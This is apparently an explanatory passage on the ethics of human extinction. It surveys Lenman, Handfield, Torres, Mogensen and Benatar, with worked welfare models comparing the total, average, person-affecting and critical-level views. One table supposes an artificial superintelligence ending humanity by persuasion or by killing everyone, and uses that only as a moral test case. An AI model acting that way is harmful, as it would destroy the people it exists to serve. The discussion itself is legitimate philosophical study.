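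Lenman does not think people should be indifferent to extinction. He compares a generation that learns it will be the last with people who had planned to have children and discover that they cannot. The last generation's loss gives it generation-centred reasons to want humanity to continue, much like those in Scheffler's later argument.

Trisel accepts Lenman's claim about the impersonal standpoint but thinks these reasons are weaker than they seem. He points out that if a girl fell down a well two weeks before the end of the human race, it would still be worth pulling her out. Scheffler agrees that relieving pain would still be worthwhile, and Lenman needs only the more modest claim that some other things depend on a longer future.

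Handfield doubts that the losses of different last generations cancel out. If the last generation has children, its members benefit because their projects continue. The children may then be the last generation instead, but this doesn't make them worse off, since otherwise they would never have existed. So postponing extinction would always benefit someone, without harming anyone as long as the new lives are worth living.

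He uses a simple model in which the well-being of generation *i* is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of generations there will ever be, *p*ᵢ is the well-being that generation *i* gets from its own time, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) is the well-being it gets from later generations continuing its projects. Suppose the last generation has *p* = 5 and *s* = 0. If it has children, *s* rises to 2 and its total well-being rises from 5 to 7. If the children also have *p* = 5, having them is good for the parents and bad for nobody. If the children have *p* = −6, the parents still gain 2, but it would be better if the children's lives had never begun.

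Handfield thinks that people will almost certainly face the second choice if humanity lasts long enough. The brightening Sun will eventually make the Earth too hot for life, and moving to other stars would only postpone the problem. People then would have strong personal reasons to continue and a strong impersonal reason to stop. So on the longest timescales, the date of extinction does matter impersonally, because it would be better for humanity to end before life becomes wretched.

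### Harmless, bad or good

Lenman's claim differs from the claims that extinction would harm nobody and that it would be good. The philosopher Émile Torres separates such views by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, only the process can be bad, so extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, the absence of people afterwards is also bad, for instance because nobody will be happy or make music. On pro-extinctionist views, that absence is an improvement, though nearly everyone who holds such a view thinks it would be wrong to kill people to bring it about.

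Torres applies the three views to extinction caused by an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human.

| What the machine does | Equivalence | Further-loss | Pro-extinctionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades everyone, with good arguments, not to have children | Nothing bad happens | An enormous loss | Very good |
| Kills everyone violently | As bad as the suffering and more than 8 billion deaths | Far worse than the deaths alone | The killing is terrible, but the world is better afterwards |
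| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Bad if death harms the person who dies | An enormous loss in any case | The killing is wrong, but the world is better afterwards |

The verdicts in the further-loss column are based on the assumption that the machine itself has no moral worth, because some people who hold further-loss views would count a machine with moral worth as a continuation of humanity. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, still thinks that violent extinction would be the worst possible catastrophe.

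Lenman is closest to the equivalence views. He accepts that extinction harms the last generation, even if everyone in it lives to old age, and claims only that this harm would be no smaller if extinction came later. He does not claim that an empty world would be an improvement.

Kaczmarek and Beard, like Kulveit, think that extinction would wrong our forebears. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, they argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would make past sacrifices for posterity less worthwhile. This is a reason not to end humanity soon, but hardly anyone in the past made sacrifices for people a million years in the future. A soldier who died in 1944 so that his grandchildren could be free has already got much of what he died for.

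### Two histories of different lengths

Suppose there are two possible histories in which 10 billion people live in each century and everyone has a lifetime welfare of 1, which represents a life well worth living. One lasts 10 centuries and contains 100 billion lives, while the other lasts 1,000 centuries and contains 10 trillion.

On the total view, a history's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, so the longer history is 100 times as good. On the average view, its value is the average welfare per life, so the two histories are equally good. On a person-affecting view, one history can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Everyone in the shorter history also lives in the longer one, with the same welfare. The people who live only in the longer one would not be worse off in the shorter one, because they would not exist. So neither history is better.

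The last column of the table adds the misfortune of being last, by lowering the welfare of the final century's people to 0.9.

| View | Everyone at 1 | Final century at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 billion against 10 trillion | 99 billion against 9.999 trillion |
| Average | 1 against 1 | 0.99 against 0.9999 |
| Person-affecting | Longer history better for nobody | Longer history better for people in the tenth century |

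As Lenman says, the misfortune of being the last generation happens once in each history. Its timing still matters on the average view, because it affects a smaller share of the lives in the longer history. On the person-affecting view, the longer history can now be better, because people in the tenth century are no longer the last.

That result depends on who makes the choice. If people in the tenth century decide whether to have children, they will benefit from having them. But suppose people today adopt a policy that determines which history happens. Handfield notes that within about 100 years, any such policy would probably lead to an entirely different set of people than any alternative would. The two histories would then have different people in the tenth century, and the longer one would be better for none of them. On a person-affecting view, people therefore have good reason to avoid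 being the last generation themselves, but almost no reason to prevent extinction 1,000 years from now.

The average view also gives a different answer if it includes the people who have already lived. If 100 billion people have lived, with an average welfare of 0.5, the average over all time is 0.75 in the shorter history and about 0.995 in the longer one. If past lives were better than future ones will be, the average view ranks the shorter history higher.

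Each of these views has consequences that are hard to accept. On the total view, 1,000 centuries of lives barely worth living, at 0.02 each, add up to 200 billion and so are better than 10 centuries of lives at 1. The philosopher Owen Clifton makes a similar objection in an abstract published by Queen's University. He argues that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, so the total view cannot explain why losing a utopia would matter terribly and losing a dystopia would not.

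On the average view, it can be better to add one person in agony than many people with decent lives. If 100 people have a welfare of 1, adding one person at −5 lowers the average to about 0.94, but adding 100 people at 0.5 lowers it to 0.75. On a person-affecting view, people seem to do nothing wrong if they carelessly bring about a much worse future, as long as different people live in it.

Mogensen also considers a critical-level view, on which a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 2, every life with welfare 1 makes the world worse, and the longer history is 100 times as bad as the shorter one.

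These sums leave out animals. Mogensen reports that the populations of land vertebrate species have fallen by 28 per cent on average over about forty years. If wild animals' lives are even slightly good, a planet without humans might be better on the total view, because it could have far more wild animals. But perhaps only a technological civilisation could protect life on Earth from the brightening Sun, in which case animals might need humans, or successors who cared about animals.

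### Whether happy lives are neutral

Many people think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse, but that adding a miserable person makes it worse. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the procreation asymmetry. Some have thought that it favours extinction, since any large population will include some miserable people. Their misery would make the future worse, and other people's happiness would not make up for it.

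Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow. The argument assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall, and people who think happy lives are neutral have reason to deny this. He shows why with an example like this one:

| | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 5 | Ben does not exist |
| World B | 5 | 1 |
| World C | 4 | 4 |

If adding a happy life is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally. So C cannot be worse than A. But C differs from A only in that Ann loses 1, which is bad, and Ben exists, which is supposed to be neutral. Ben's happy life must therefore be able to cancel Ann's loss.

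Happy lives can cancel miserable ones in the same way. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 5 and two people join her, each with a welfare of 1. This world is not worse than Ann's world alone. It would plausibly be better if one newcomer had 5 and the other −1, since the gain of 4 outweighs the loss of 2. So adding a miserable person along with a happy one need not make the world worse. The asymmetry supports anti-natalism, the view that people should not have children, only if too many of those children would be miserable.

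Adding a neutral life can also cancel a gain to someone else. Suppose Ann would have a welfare of 5 if only she existed, but 6 if Ben also existed with a welfare of 1, as a last generation might benefit from having children. The world with Ben at 1 is worse than one in which both have 5, which is no better than the world with only Ann. So adding Ben at 1 does not make the world better, even though Ann gains. This supports Lenman's distinction between the two kinds of reason. The last generation could have a good reason of its own to want children, even if having them would not make the world better.

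### Benatar's asymmetry between pain and pleasure

David Benatar's argument against having children is similar. He says that pain is bad and pleasure is good for people who exist. If someone never exists, the absence of their pain is good, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. So never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. Benatar concludes that any life with some pain is worse than never existing, so he welcomes the end of humanity.

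Mogensen objects to Benatar's further assumption that something bad plus something neutral must be bad. Suppose one life has a welfare of 1 in both of its stages and no pain, while another has 5 in the first stage and −1 in the second because of mild suffering. Benatar accepts that the first life is no worse than never existing. The second seems better than the first, so it can't be worse than never existing either, even though it contains pain.

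Benatar could avoid this conclusion by denying that pain is ever worth suffering for greater happiness at another time, but then nobody could benefit from a painful operation that gave them ten happy years. He also argues that people's lives are much worse than they think. In a survey that Mogensen cites, nearly 84 per cent of respondents said they were very or quite happy, but Benatar thinks such answers are too optimistic. Even if he is right about many people, it doesn't follow that every life with a headache in it is bad.

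### Which premise supports the nihilist position

Lenman's conclusion depends much less on the impersonal standpoint than on his denial that extra good lives make the world better. Bostrom judges from the same standpoint and still thinks extinction would be an immense loss. A judge outside time can still compare numbers of good lives, and if each one adds value, she will prefer that humanity last 1,000 centuries rather than 10.

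The denial is easier to accept when a couple decide not to have a third child, since few people think they have made the world worse. It is harder to believe that a universe full of happy people would be no better than one with nobody in it.

Even if extra happy lives are neutral, it doesn't follow that the two histories are equally good. Suppose that a world containing only Ann were exactly as good as a world in which Ben also lives with a welfare of 5, and exactly as good as one in which he has a welfare of 6. The two worlds with Ben would then be equally good, although Ben is better off in one and Ann is no worse off. Mogensen therefore finds it more plausible that adding a happy person makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. On this interpretation, the values of the two histories may not be comparable. Neutrality therefore doesn't establish the replacement ratio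 of 1 that the nihilist position requires.

Neutrality also applies to successors. Someone who accepts it can still want humanity to continue for the sake of people alive now, but has no reason to build a successor just to fill the galaxy with happy minds.
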